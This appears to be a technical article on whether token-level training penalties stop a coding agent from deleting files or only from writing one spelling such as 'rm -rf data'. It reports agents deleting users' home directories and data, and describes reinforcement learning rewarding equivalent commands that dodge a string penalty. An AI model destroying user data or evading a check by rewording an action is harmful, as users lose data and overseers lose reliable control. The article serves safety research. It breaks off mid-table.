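# Token-level penalties on dangerous command arguments: aversion to a string or avoidance of the action

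## One dangerous action, many ways to write it

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token is a word or a fragment of one. A token-level penalty is a training loss that lowers the probability of selected tokens and leaves the rest of the output alone. If a model that runs commands on a computer tends to write a command that destroys files, developers can pick out the tokens that make the command dangerous and train the model until those tokens become improbable at that point in the output.

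Computers usually accept many commands that have the same result. Training that makes one of them unlikely may leave the others as likely as before, or make them more likely. The model would then avoid a string of characters but still delete users' files. Testing can show whether a given penalty does this or stops the deletion however the model writes it, but the result depends partly on what the tester counts.

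### A deletion in the wrong folder

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out its requests. In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to tidy a project with two folders. The `build` folder holds generated files that anyone can recreate in a minute, and `data` holds the only copy of the user's records. The agent lists the folders, mistakes `data` for leftovers and deletes it.

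It does so through a tool call, a structured request to run a program or function, with a name and arguments. Here the name is that of a command-line tool and the only argument is a line of text:

`{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "rm -rf data"}}`

The surrounding program reads the request, passes the line to the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) and returns any output to the model as further text. `rm` is the standard Unix program for removing files. The command's surface form is the exact sequence of tokens the model wrote. Its effect is the change it makes to files, data or other systems, here the loss of `data`.

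The model produces that line one token at a time, before anything runs. A tokeniser divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the system selects one and appends it. The probability of a sequence of tokens is therefore the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Suppose that after `rm -` the model gives 0.60 to `rf` and 0.25 to `r`, and that after `rm -rf` it gives 0.90 to ` data`. The continuation `rf data` then has a probability of 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. If the system selects `r` instead, the command can still become `rm -r -f data`, whose remaining tokens have their own probabilities.

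### Equivalent commands

The string `-rf` combines two options. GNU coreutils' *rm(1)*, the manual page for the `rm` found on most Linux systems, lists `-r`, `-R` and `--recursive` as the same option, which removes directories and their contents. It lists `-f` and `--force` as another, which suppresses prompts and ignores files that do not exist. The POSIX standard, the common specification for Unix-like systems, also defines `-r` as "Equivalent to -R" and gives `rm -Rf junk` as an example of removal without prompts (The Open Group, 2024). Under the general conventions in The Open Group's *The Single UNIX Specification, Version 2* (1997), options that take no value can share a hyphen, and the order of different options should not matter.

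So `rm -rf data`, `rm -r -f data` and `rm --recursive --force data` do the same thing. These rules allow sixteen ways to write the two options, twelve with them separate and four with them grouped, without changing the rest of the command.

Two commands are equivalent if they are written differently but have the same effect in a given state of the system. The most trivial differences are in how options are spelled. A command that deletes a folder can also give its path in full or relative to the current folder, the deletion can be put inside a script, and other programs can delete files too. Other tasks also have equivalent commands. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021), a report on a contest in translating English into commands for the Bash shell, gives three different programs that all list every file under a folder. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language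 to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 300 tasks and found a second working command for every one. They set out to write exactly two commands per task, so the set can't be used to estimate how many exist.

There is no general method for listing every equivalent of a dangerous command so that a developer can penalise them all. Bash can express any computation, and as Agarwal and colleagues point out, this makes it undecidable whether two commands achieve the same task, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every pair. People can instead run both commands in identical copies of a system and compare the results. Westenfelder and colleagues compare the printed output and the system's final state. For a deletion, the state matters more because a successful `rm` normally prints nothing.

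The words "in a given state" matter in the definition because a command's effect depends on the state in which it runs. `data` is a relative path, so it refers to whatever has that name in the agent's current folder. In the invented project it holds irreplaceable records, but in another folder the same path might name a disposable cache. State can also make two different commands look equivalent. Agarwal and colleagues note that if a folder holds only `.txt` files, a command to delete everything in it and a command to delete only its `.txt` files both leave it empty.

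The shell expands what the user types before passing it to a program. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) describes this process, called word expansion, in which the shell replaces `~` with the user's home directory, variables with their current values, and patterns with the names of matching files. The same command text can therefore act on different targets at different times. The paper cites a script from the games platform Steam that wiped users' drives because its programmers had misunderstood expansion.

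Agents make the same sort of mistake. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of unexpected deletions by the model GPT-5.6 (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). Most often, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that normally holds the location of the user's home directory, at a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Deleting `$HOME` would have been harmless if the variable had held the value the model intended, so nobody could have distinguished the two cases by inspecting the command's tokens alone.

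### A penalty on the dangerous tokens

Suppose the developer of the tidying agent has a log of the bad run and wants to train against it. The log divides into a prefix, here everything up to and including `rm -`, and a bad continuation, `rf data`, followed by the punctuation that closes the tool call. A mask, a list of ones and zeros, marks the tokens to which the loss applies. Real tokenisers may divide the line differently, but the principle is the same:

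| Token | `rm` | `-` | `rf` | `data` | closing punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | prefix | prefix | bad continuation | bad continuation | end of the call |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For each token with a one, the developer adds the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the unwanted token. Over the whole line this comes to

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log(1 − pₜ)

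where mₜ is the mask at position t and pₜ is the probability of the token at that position, given the prefix and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms and the probabilities above, `rf` contributes −log 0.40, about 0.92, and `data` contributes −log 0.10, about 2.30. Once training has pushed a token down to a probability of 0.01, its contribution is only about 0.01, and the penalty has almost nothing left to do. The closer p is to one, the faster the loss grows.

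Every term in this formula is conditional on the logged text. The loss covers `rf` after this particular prefix and `data` after `rm -rf`, but it has no term for `data` after `rm -r -f`. Training can affect that case only indirectly, through weights that the two contexts share or through the probability removed from `rf`, which must go to other tokens because the probabilities at each step sum to one.

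The loss comes from work on a different problem. Language models of the late 2010s often got stuck repeating a phrase, and Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed training them not to. At each position in the training text, they kept the ordinary likelihood loss, −log p for the correct next token, and added the unlikelihood loss for tokens that had already appeared in the context, except the correct one. They then measured the share of duplicate four-word sequences in a continuation when the model always chose its most probable next word. On Wikipedia text, this share fell from 44.2% with ordinary training to 28.3% with the added penalty, and to 5.8% when they also applied the loss to repeats in text the model had generated itself. The share in human text was 0.6%.

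The drop from 28.3% to 5.8% came from training on the model's own output. Welleck and colleagues had introduced that stage because the token-level penalty is applied only to prefixes from the training data. An agent at work will likewise meet many situations that appear in no log. With repetition, the unwanted string is more or less the harm itself, although a model could still repeat itself in different words, which a count of four-word sequences would miss. The loss's success against repetition is therefore weak evidence that it will work against harmful effects such as a deletion, where the string is only a means.

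Penalties target particular tokens rather than the whole command mainly because good commands need nearly all of the same text. Willison (2025) records a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac with the line `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three arguments are typical folder names in a software project. Without the final `~/`, which stands for the home directory, the command could be an ordinary clean-up. A penalty on the whole line would also make the model less likely to produce `rm`, the spaces, the folder names and the format of the tool call.

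Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They trained small models on pairs of turns, one good and one bad, that followed the same prefix. In an early round, the penalised span ran to the end of the bad turn and so included the closing tag that every valid tool call needs. Models trained with two of their objectives, neither the unlikelihood loss, left 29% to 68% of their tool calls unclosed. That round also had errors in the scaling of the losses, so the misplaced span may not account for all of the damage. In the corrected version, the span starts at the first token where the bad turn differs from the good one and stops before any ending the two turns share. Researchers who train models to write secure code use masks for much the same reason.

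Choosing a mask still means choosing what the model should learn. If the developer in the example penalises only `data`, the model is trained against one folder name. Penalising only `rf` discourages forced recursive deletion in general, including the sensible removal of `build`. The usual safeguard is to mix in examples of good behaviour, trained with the ordinary likelihood loss, such as a turn in which the agent asks whether it may remove `data`, or one in which it clears `build` as requested.

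### What the model may do afterwards

String aversion means that the model avoids the penalised string but still produces equivalents. The tidying agent stops writing `rm -rf data` but still deletes the records, using `rm -r -f data` or another command. It need not intend to evade the penalty. If the agent still mistakes `data` for leftovers and one way of removing it has become improbable, the remaining ways are the most probable text.

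Action avoidance means that the model produces the harmful effect less often, whichever way the action is written. The agent might instead check what `data` contains, ask the user, or leave the folder alone. Developers who apply the penalty presumably want this, although the formula has no term for the folder's contents or the user's wishes.

Avoidance can also spread to harmless look-alikes. An agent with this problem spares `data`, but it also refuses to clear `build` when the user explicitly asks. Kovalenko and Redchych report a similar effect. They penalised a small office agent for eighteen types of mistake, including handling items one call at a time when a single batch call would have done. They then tested it in a simulated online shop that was not used in training. On tasks that involved adding several items to the cart, the model trained with the unlikelihood loss succeeded 30%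 of the time, against 96% for a comparison model trained without the penalty. They attribute the drop to the resemblance between the penalised behaviour and the shopping task. That seems plausible, but the run penalised all eighteen types together, so the drop cannot be traced to any one of them.

Real models can fall in between, causing less of the harmful effect, sometimes switching to other spellings, and losing some useful behaviour.

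### String rate and effect rate

Two measurements help to tell these outcomes apart. The string rate is the share of test runs in which the penalised surface form appears. The effect rate is the share of test runs in which the harmful effect occurs, however the model writes the command. Suppose a tester gives the agent the tidying task 200 times, and in another 200 runs asks it outright to clear `build`. All the counts below are invented:

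| | Runs with `rm -rf data` | Runs that delete `data` another way | String rate | Effect rate | `build` cleared on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 108 | 12 | 54% | 60% | 95% |
| After, string aversion | 0 | 114 | 0% | 57% | 94% |
| After, action avoidance | 0 | 4 | 0% | 2% | 93% |
| After, spreading avoidance | 0 | 4 | 0% | 2% | 31% |

A tester who looked only at the string rate after training would report complete success in all three cases. Yet in the first case, 114 of 200 users would have lost their records, compared with 120 before training. The effect rate shows that failure, but it is the same for action avoidance and for avoidance that spreads. Only the runs with a legitimate request distinguish those two.

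The string rate can also count harmless commands. If the agent has moved to a folder that contains no `data`, the command `rm -rf data` does nothing, and it prints no error because `-f` ignores missing files. The run raises the string rate but not the effect rate.

The string rate is popular because measuring it takes only a text search. Measuring the effect rate requires running the commands in an isolated copy of the system and checking the result, in this case whether `data` still exists with its contents intact. If the tester leaves `data` empty in that copy, a deletion destroys no records, and a check that looks only for lost records will pass. Agarwal and colleagues describe a partial remedy from research on database queries, which is to run each command in several different environments so that a coincidence in one is less likely to hide a real difference.

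## Where the probability goes when one spelling is penalised

The probability that a penalty takes from one token goes to others, and the developer doesn't choose which. At a single position, calculus shows fairly clearly that most of the gain goes to the alternative that was already most likely. After `rm`, that alternative may well be another way to write the same deletion.

### The push on each token

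A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, works out how fast the loss changes with each quantity and shifts each one a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Raising the logit of the penalised token c increases p_c at the rate p_c(1 − p_c). Raising the logit of any other token j decreases p_c at the rate p_c·p_j. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p_c), grows with p_c at the rate 1/(1 − p_c). Multiplying these rates gives

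∂L/∂z_c = p_c

∂L/∂z_j = −p_c · p_j / (1 − p_c)

Gradient descent moves each logit against the sign of its derivative, so the penalised logit falls and all the others rise. The fraction p_j/(1 − p_c) is token j's share of the probability not assigned to c. An alternative with half of that probability therefore gets half of the total rise in the other logits, and a token the model would almost never write gets almost none.

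Some training methods instead minimise log p_c, the ordinary likelihood loss with its sign reversed. Its derivatives are 1 − p_c for the penalised token's logit and −p_j for each of the others. These are in the same proportions as the derivatives of the unlikelihood loss, so both losses push the logits in the same direction, but the unlikelihood push is p_c/(1 − p_c) times as strong.

The difference between unlikelihood and minimising log p_c matters most for rare commands. At p_c = 0.60, the push on the penalised logit is 0.60 for unlikelihood and 0.40 for log p_c. At p_c = 0.001, it is 0.001 for unlikelihood and 0.999 for log p_c. If a developer finds a disastrous command in a log, but the model assigns its key token a probability of 0.001, the unlikelihood loss will hardly change the model. Minimising log p_c will change it, but that push never fades, because log p_c has no lower bound.

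### A worked example

Suppose an agent has written `rm` and assigns the made-up probabilities in the table's "Before" column to the possible next tokens. The example treats each option as a single token and groups the other harmless tokens into one. The agent then names the `data` folder. `-rf`, `-r` and `--recursive` all delete the folder, while `-i` asks for confirmation first.

| Next token | Before | `-rf` removed, rest rescaled | After gradient steps |
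|---|---|---|---|
| `-rf` | 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 |
| `-r` | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| `--recursive` | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.03 |
| `-i` | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| other harmless tokens | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.03 |
| **Destructive total** | **0.85** | **0.625** | **0.89** |

The simplest guess is that `-rf` disappears and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Each then becomes 2.5 times as likely, and the destructive total falls from 0.85 to 0.625. The string rate is zero, but the agent still deletes the folder in most runs.

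Gradient descent does worse than that. On the first step, the logit of `-rf` falls by 0.60 times the step size, while the logit of `-r` rises by 0.30 times the step size, that of `-i` by 0.15, and the other two by 0.075 each. A larger rise in a logit multiplies the probability by a larger factor, so the ratio of `-r` to `-i` grows, which makes the rises on the next step more unequal. The last column shows the result of many small steps, until `-rf` reaches 0.01. By then `-r` is about ten times as likely as `-i`, up from twice as likely at the start. The destructive total first falls to about 0.77, then climbs, and passes its original level when `-rf` is at about 0.02. A developer who tracked only `-rf` would miss this climb, because the probability of `-rf` falls throughout.

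The outcome depends on which alternative is more probable at the start. If `-i` begins at 0.20 and `-r` at 0.10, the same steps take `-i` to 0.85, and the destructive total falls from 0.75 to 0.12. The same loss can therefore produce something close to string aversion or something close to action avoidance.

The calculation changes the five logits directly and uses no loss other than the penalty. In a real model the logits depend on shared weights, and developers usually add examples of good behaviour, which raise the probability of particular alternatives. The last column therefore shows the direction in which the penalty shifts probability, but doesn't predict how a trained agent would behave.

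### Tokens that nobody meant to promote

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, noticed the same side effect in work on repetitive text. They divided the vocabulary at each position into the correct token, the penalised tokens and irrelevant tokens (all the rest). They showed from the gradients that token-level unlikelihood raises the probability of the irrelevant tokens, and they thought the model might then repeat those tokens.

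They also found that penalising several tokens at once can make one of them more likely. With one unlikelihood term per token, each term raises the logit of every other token, including the other penalised ones. In the invented example, adding a second term for `-r` makes the loss's derivative with respect to the `-r` logit 0.20 × (1 − 0.60/0.40) = −0.10, so descent at first makes `-r` more likely. The effect reverses once the probability of `-rf` drops below 0.50. A loss on the summed probability of the unwanted tokens avoids the problem.

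As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues proposed a loss that compares each unwanted token with the correct one and leaves the logits of irrelevant tokens alone. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured the share of repeated four-word sequences when the model always chose the most likely next token. The share was 50.9% with ordinary training, 33.9% with token-level unlikelihood and 0.8% with their loss. However, the model trained with their loss was much worse at predicting short passages of human text.

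For the agent, the equivalent would be to contrast `-rf` with `-i`. If training lowers the logit of `-rf` and raises that of `-i` by the same amount until the probability of `-rf` is 0.01, `-i` ends at 0.88 and the destructive total at 0.11. But the developer has to name a good alternative at that exact position, and the right response is often to stop before writing `rm`.

### The squeezing effect

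*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) introduced the term "squeezing effect" for the tendency of a penalty to favour the most likely alternative. The paper studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their log probabilities. Other researchers had noticed that DPO often makes the preferred response less likely as well as the rejected one, which means that other responses must be gaining probability.

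Their mathematical model is much simpler than a language model. It predicts a single token, holds the internal representation of the input fixed, and trains only the final layer, which turns this representation into logits. In this model, they proved that a step that lowers log p_c always makes the penalised token less likely and the most likely of the other tokens more likely. If all the tokens start out equally likely, the others share the gain equally. Unlikelihood changes the logits in the same direction, so these results also hold for a single token penalised that way.

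The effect on the remaining tokens is less certain. Ren and Sutherland describe a general trend in which likely tokens gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. The trend is stronger when the model is already confident or when the penalised token is already improbable. The table has the same pattern. `--recursive` and `-i` end up less likely than they started, although every step raised their logits, because the logit of `-r` rose much faster.

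Penalising an output that is already improbable can do damage. In a simulation with 50 possible outputs, penalising the likeliest one moved probability to the next few likely ones and hardly changed the rest. Penalising an output with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the likeliest one and sharply lowered all the others, including three that had been fairly likely. That simulation used log p_c. At such a low probability, the unlikelihood push would be about 100,000 times weaker, so this kind of damage is mainly a risk of the log p_c loss.

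They then trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO and tracked the probabilities of various responses. All of these probabilities eventually fell, while the total log probability of the most likely token at each position kept rising. This fits the squeezing effect but doesn't prove that the effect was the cause.

Reworded versions of the rejected responses lost probability faster than reworded versions of the preferred ones, though more slowly than the rejected wording itself. This favours penalties, because some of the downward push apparently reached other wordings. The measurements covered only the probabilities of chat responses, so they don't show whether an agent would stop taking an action.

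### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement" and explain it differently from Ren and Sutherland. A token's logit is the inner product of a hidden state, which represents the text so far, and the token's output vector. Ren and Sutherland hold the hidden state fixed, while Razin and colleagues let training change it freely, as though it were a parameter, and study the limit of very small training steps.

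A proof for one training pair with one-token responses shows that the preferred token's probability is pushed down harder the more its output vector aligns with the rejected token's. The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose output vectors point in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one. Output vectors partly encode meaning, so if the two responses mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction can cancel their shared meaning and leave a direction that has little to do with either.

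Training a model to prefer a response can make that response less likely. OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to answer "No" rather than "Never", using a single prompt in each run. Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, was trained to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts in the data, both the preferred and the rejected response were refusals, so the training often penalised one refusal in favour of another.

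For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter, and Razin and colleagues used them to score how similarly the model represents two responses. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. A developer who pairs good and bad commands therefore can't use the amount of text they share to tell which pairs are risky.

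Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing explains displacement, but Razin and colleagues replied that it can't in the setting of Ren and Sutherland's own proof. With a single token and a fixed hidden state, the push to reject one token raises each bystander's logit by p_j, and the push to prefer the other token lowers it by the same amount. These cancel, leaving a push of +1 on the preferred token and −1 on the rejected one, so the preferred token always gains probability.

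In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) accepts that the pushes cancel in one step, but argues that they stop cancelling once the two responses diverge, because each later token then has a different context. The leftover squeezing, he argues, builds up over training. To test this, he trained a toy model with a 16-token vocabulary on random sequences. Training on preferred sequences alone made its predictions flatter, and adding an equal number of rejected ones made them more sharply peaked. This supports his account of how squeezing can survive pairing, but the model had fixed features, so it can't test Razin and colleagues' claim about changing hidden states.

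This dispute largely doesn't apply to a bare token-level penalty, because there is no preferred token at the same position to cancel the squeeze. Changes in the hidden state still matter, and here they may help the developer. The same kind of calculation, applied to the unlikelihood loss, shows that the hidden state moves away from the penalised token's output vector and towards the probability-weighted average of the alternatives' vectors. This lowers the logits of tokens whose vectors closely resemble the penalised token's.

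In the invented example, suppose that all the output vectors have length one and that every pair is at right angles except `-rf` and `-r`. The change in the hidden state then raises `-r` if the cosine similarity of those two vectors is below 0.5 and lowers it if the similarity is above 0.5. A model that represents the two options as near-synonyms would therefore tend to avoid both. Changes to the output vectors still favour `-r`, as in the table, so the net result depends on which effect is larger, and the algebra alone can't settle that for a particular model.

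### Later measurements and remedies

More recent work has mostly tried to limit the damage. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured where the probability went when they trained Pythia-410M, a small research model, on a public set of chat preferences. With standard DPO, the log probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses fell by 26.35. The log probability of the most likely output rose by 5.85, while that of unrelated responses fell by about 25 to 28, depending on the measure. The gap between preferred and rejected responses, which DPO is meant to widen, grew by 14.45, so the training succeeded by that standard.

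Their remedy multiplies the penalty on each rejected response by a factor between zero and one, which shrinks as the response becomes improbable. Preferred responses then gained 1.17 to 1.30, and the gap between preferred and rejected responses still grew by 8.48 to 8.90. Ren and Sutherland had proposed training the model on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones weren't already improbable when it began. In Mouiche and Bahi's test this did not help, and preferred responses still fell by 12.20. The unlikelihood loss already has a similar factor, since its push weakens as p_c falls. It may therefore do less harm to unrelated outputs, but the weakening does not stop `-r` from replacing `-rf` while `-rf` is still common.

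*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for squeezing in models that process both images and text. It attributes squeezing to training that keeps pushing too hard against answers the model already rejects easily, even though their loss is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon. It attributes them to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, and proposes using an existing training method that penalises such curvature. These papers study how to preserve good answers in preference training, and don't test whether a model stops causing an effect that it can produce in several ways.

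### Commands that branch off earlier

The alternatives so far have all been options after `rm`. An equivalent command that starts with a different program differs from the logged text one step earlier, at a position the mask does not cover. Suppose the agent starts with `rm` in 90% of runs and with another program that deletes the folder in 6%. A penalty that removed every destructive use of `rm` would still leave that 6% unchanged, unless training on the later position also changed the probabilities at the earlier one.

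It can, through the shared weights. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one small training step on the log probabilities in another context as approximately

Δ log π ≈ −η · A · K · G

Here η is the step size and G is the set of derivatives at the penalised position. K measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits in one context also moves them in the other, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log probability. If K is close to zero, the logits in the second context barely change. The contexts just before and just after `rm` are nearly the same, so K may be substantial here. But G mostly concerns option tokens such as `-rf` and `-r`, which are unlikely to start a command, and its effect on the choice of program is hard to predict.

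Razin and colleagues had the same difficulty with preference pairs. They derived a formula for the change in probability of any response that begins with a different token from both members of the pair, but its terms can have either sign, so they could not say in general which responses would become more likely. For responses that share an opening with the rejected one, an extra term pushes the probability down. By the same logic, a token-level penalty should work best on equivalent commands that contain the penalised token and differ only after it, and its effect is least certain on those that differ before it.

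### Selection by reward

Reinforcement learning can also favour equivalent commands. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts with above-average scores more likely. If the score rewards the result but the penalty applies only to a particular string, an equivalent command gets the reward without the penalty.

Suppose a badly designed checker gives the tidying agent one point whenever the project ends up with fewer folders, so that deleting `data` counts as success. The developer subtracts two points if `-rf` appears. In 20 invented runs with the same starting probabilities as before, the scores are:

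| Next token | Runs | For the result | Penalty | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-rf` | 12 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −0.65 |
| `-r` | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.35 |
| `--recursive` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.35 |
| `-i` | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.35 |
| other harmless tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.35 |

The average score is −0.35. Harmless runs have a positive advantage at first, but only because so many runs incur the penalty. Once `-rf` has disappeared, if the other behaviours keep their relative proportions, the average is 0.625. Deleting the folder with an equivalent command then has an advantage of +0.375, and leaving it alone has an advantage of −0.625. Training then discourages the safe behaviour until nearly every run deletes the folder.

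The squeezing effect mostly raises the probability of the most likely alternative, but here a run with `--recursive` gets the same advantage as one with `-r`, despite being four times rarer. It also doesn't matter where the command departs from the penalised text. An equivalent command that starts with a different program also scores one point, so training reinforces it as soon as it appears in a run. Researchers who penalised particular strings in models' written reasoning similarly reported that the strings disappeared but the rewarded behaviour continued.

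This kind of selection requires a reward for the harmful result. If the checker gave no point for deleting `data`, the equivalents and the harmless options would all score zero and have the same advantage. If the checker kept the point but subtracted two whenever `data` was missing at the end, all three deleting options would score −1 and the harmless ones 0. The average score would be −0.85, so training would favour leaving the folder alone, whichever spelling the agent had used before.

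## Why a loss on tokens may not carry over to paraphrases

Whether a penalty on `-rf` also makes `-r` less likely depends on whether training changes how the model treats a meaning or only how it treats particular tokens. The most direct comparison of these possibilities comes from reward models, which score responses. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two nearly identical kinds of reward model. The kind that scores a response by its probability usually did worse than the other on reworded responses, and in one test it ranked nearly all of them in the wrong order.

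### Two ways to score a response

A reward model gives each response a number, which should be higher for better responses. An explicit reward model takes the language model's hidden state at the end of the response, also called the hidden representation, and computes its inner product with a single trained vector, called a linear head:

r_explicit(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden representation and u the head. An implicit reward model has no head. Its score depends on how much more likely the response has become since training began:

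r_implicit(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

π is the model's current probability for the response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is a positive constant. Both kinds learn from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with a loss that shrinks as the preferred response's score pulls ahead. For the implicit model, this is the DPO loss from the previous section, so an implicit reward model is simply a language model trained with DPO.

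An implicit model is a useful stand-in for a token-level penalty because both work by changing the probabilities of tokens. If lowering the probability of one response reliably lowered that of its paraphrases, an implicit model would usually rank paraphrases correctly.

### How one update reaches another response

Razin and colleagues calculated how one small training step on a pair (y⁺ preferred, y⁻ rejected) changes the score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed, so that only the head or the tokens' output vectors change. For the explicit model,

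Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

where η is the step size and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The score rises if the representation of the new response is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Its tokens matter only through the representation. If a model represents two equivalent commands with nearly the same vector, a step that lowers the score of one lowers the other by about as much.

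The implicit model's update compares the new response with each training response token by token. Every pair of tokens contributes the similarity of their contexts, multiplied by a coefficient. For a token a in the new response and a token b in the training response, the coefficient is

ρ = 1[a = b] − π(a | b's context) − π(b | a's context) + Σᵥ π(v | a's context) · π(v | b's context)

The first term is one if the tokens match and zero otherwise. The update adds the contributions from the preferred response and subtracts those from the rejected one. When the tokens match, ρ is positive, so the new response's probability moves in the same direction as the training response's if the contexts are similar. When they differ, ρ can be negative, which reverses the effect. This is most likely when each token would have been probable in the other's place, as with two options that do the same thing.

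The invented agent from the previous section gives `-rf` a probability of 0.60 and `-r` a probability of 0.20 after `rm`. For `-rf` compared with itself, ρ is 1 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.415 = 0.215, so penalising `-rf` lowers its probability. For `-r` compared with `-rf`, ρ is 0 − 0.20 − 0.60 + 0.415 = −0.385, so the same penalty raises the probability of `-r`. The unlikelihood loss multiplies both values of ρ by 1.5 without changing their signs. A similar context makes the unwanted rise in `-r` larger, whereas with the linear head, similar representations help a penalty spread to an equivalent.

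Shared tokens help the penalty carry over to a paraphrase. The command `rm -r -f data` ends with the same folder name as the logged command, and the mask covers that name. Suppose the model gives `data` a probability of 0.90 after either set of options and gives the remaining 0.10 to one other token. Then ρ is 0.02, and the unlikelihood loss multiplies it by nine, to 0.18. Because this value is positive, penalising `data` after `rm -rf` also lowers its probability after `rm -r -f` if the two contexts are similar. The change in the probability of the whole command is the sum of many such terms, some of which raise it and some of which lower it.

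### Tokens that never appear in training

Theorem 2 of the paper describes an extreme case. It assumes that the hidden representations are fixed, every training response is a single token, both models can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. Gradient descent then brings both models to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On pairs of tokens that appeared in no training response, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 0.5 throughout training, however well the hidden representations capture meaning. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least those unseen pairs that are ranked correctly by the vector that separates the preferred training representations from the rejected ones by the widest margin.

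The figure of 0.5 comes from ties, which the paper counts as half correct. As explained in the previous section, when single-token pairs are used with fixed representations, the updates to all tokens other than the preferred and rejected ones cancel. The output vectors of unseen tokens therefore never move, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two unseen tokens does not change. Training an agent this way to prefer `-i` to `-rf` would not teach it whether `-r` is worse than another option absent from the data.

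A bare penalty lacks this cancellation, so it mostly raises the probability of the most likely alternative. It therefore works less well than the theorem implies if that alternative is another way to delete the folder, and better if the alternative is harmless.

Razin and colleagues also cite Im and Li's proof that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to unseen prompts if the responses are the same as in training. Together, the two results come close to describing string aversion. The lower probability of `-rf` would carry over to new projects and requests, but not to other spellings.

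### A test with reworded answers

To test whether this happens when all of a model's parameters can change, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on a very simple task. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never", and always marked the agreeing answers as preferred. They used 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds on each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

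Both the explicit and the implicit models ranked the original answers perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models still scored 1.0, while the implicit models scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the test prompts. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than the theorem's 0.5. The model trained to prefer agreement almost always preferred disagreement once the wording changed. The choice of paraphrases may explain part of this. Both reworded agreeing answers begin with "My response would be", and two of the four original disagreeing answers begin with "My judgement". Training had made "My" less likely as an opening word, and the formula above implies that this should carry over to any answer that starts the same way. The result is good evidence that implicit models rely on tokens, but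 with only two paraphrases on each side, it can't show how often rewording reverses a preference.

The language models did represent the difference in meaning. Before any training, a separator fitted to the representations of the original answers also ranked the paraphrases correctly in every case for the chat-tuned models and in about 97% of cases for the others. A third kind of reward model, which scores an answer by the probability of "Yes" when the language model is asked whether the answer is correct, also ranked the paraphrases perfectly. Its score is also a token's probability, but that token is a verdict on the answer rather than part of it. The errors on paraphrases therefore seem to come from training on the tokens of the response itself, rather than from a failure to recognise that two answers mean the same thing.

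### Chat and mathematics

In larger experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chat responses, or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of solutions to math problems. GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the meaning and reuse as little of the wording as possible. RewardBench is a separate collection of tests for reward models.

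| Trained on | Tested on | Linear head | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
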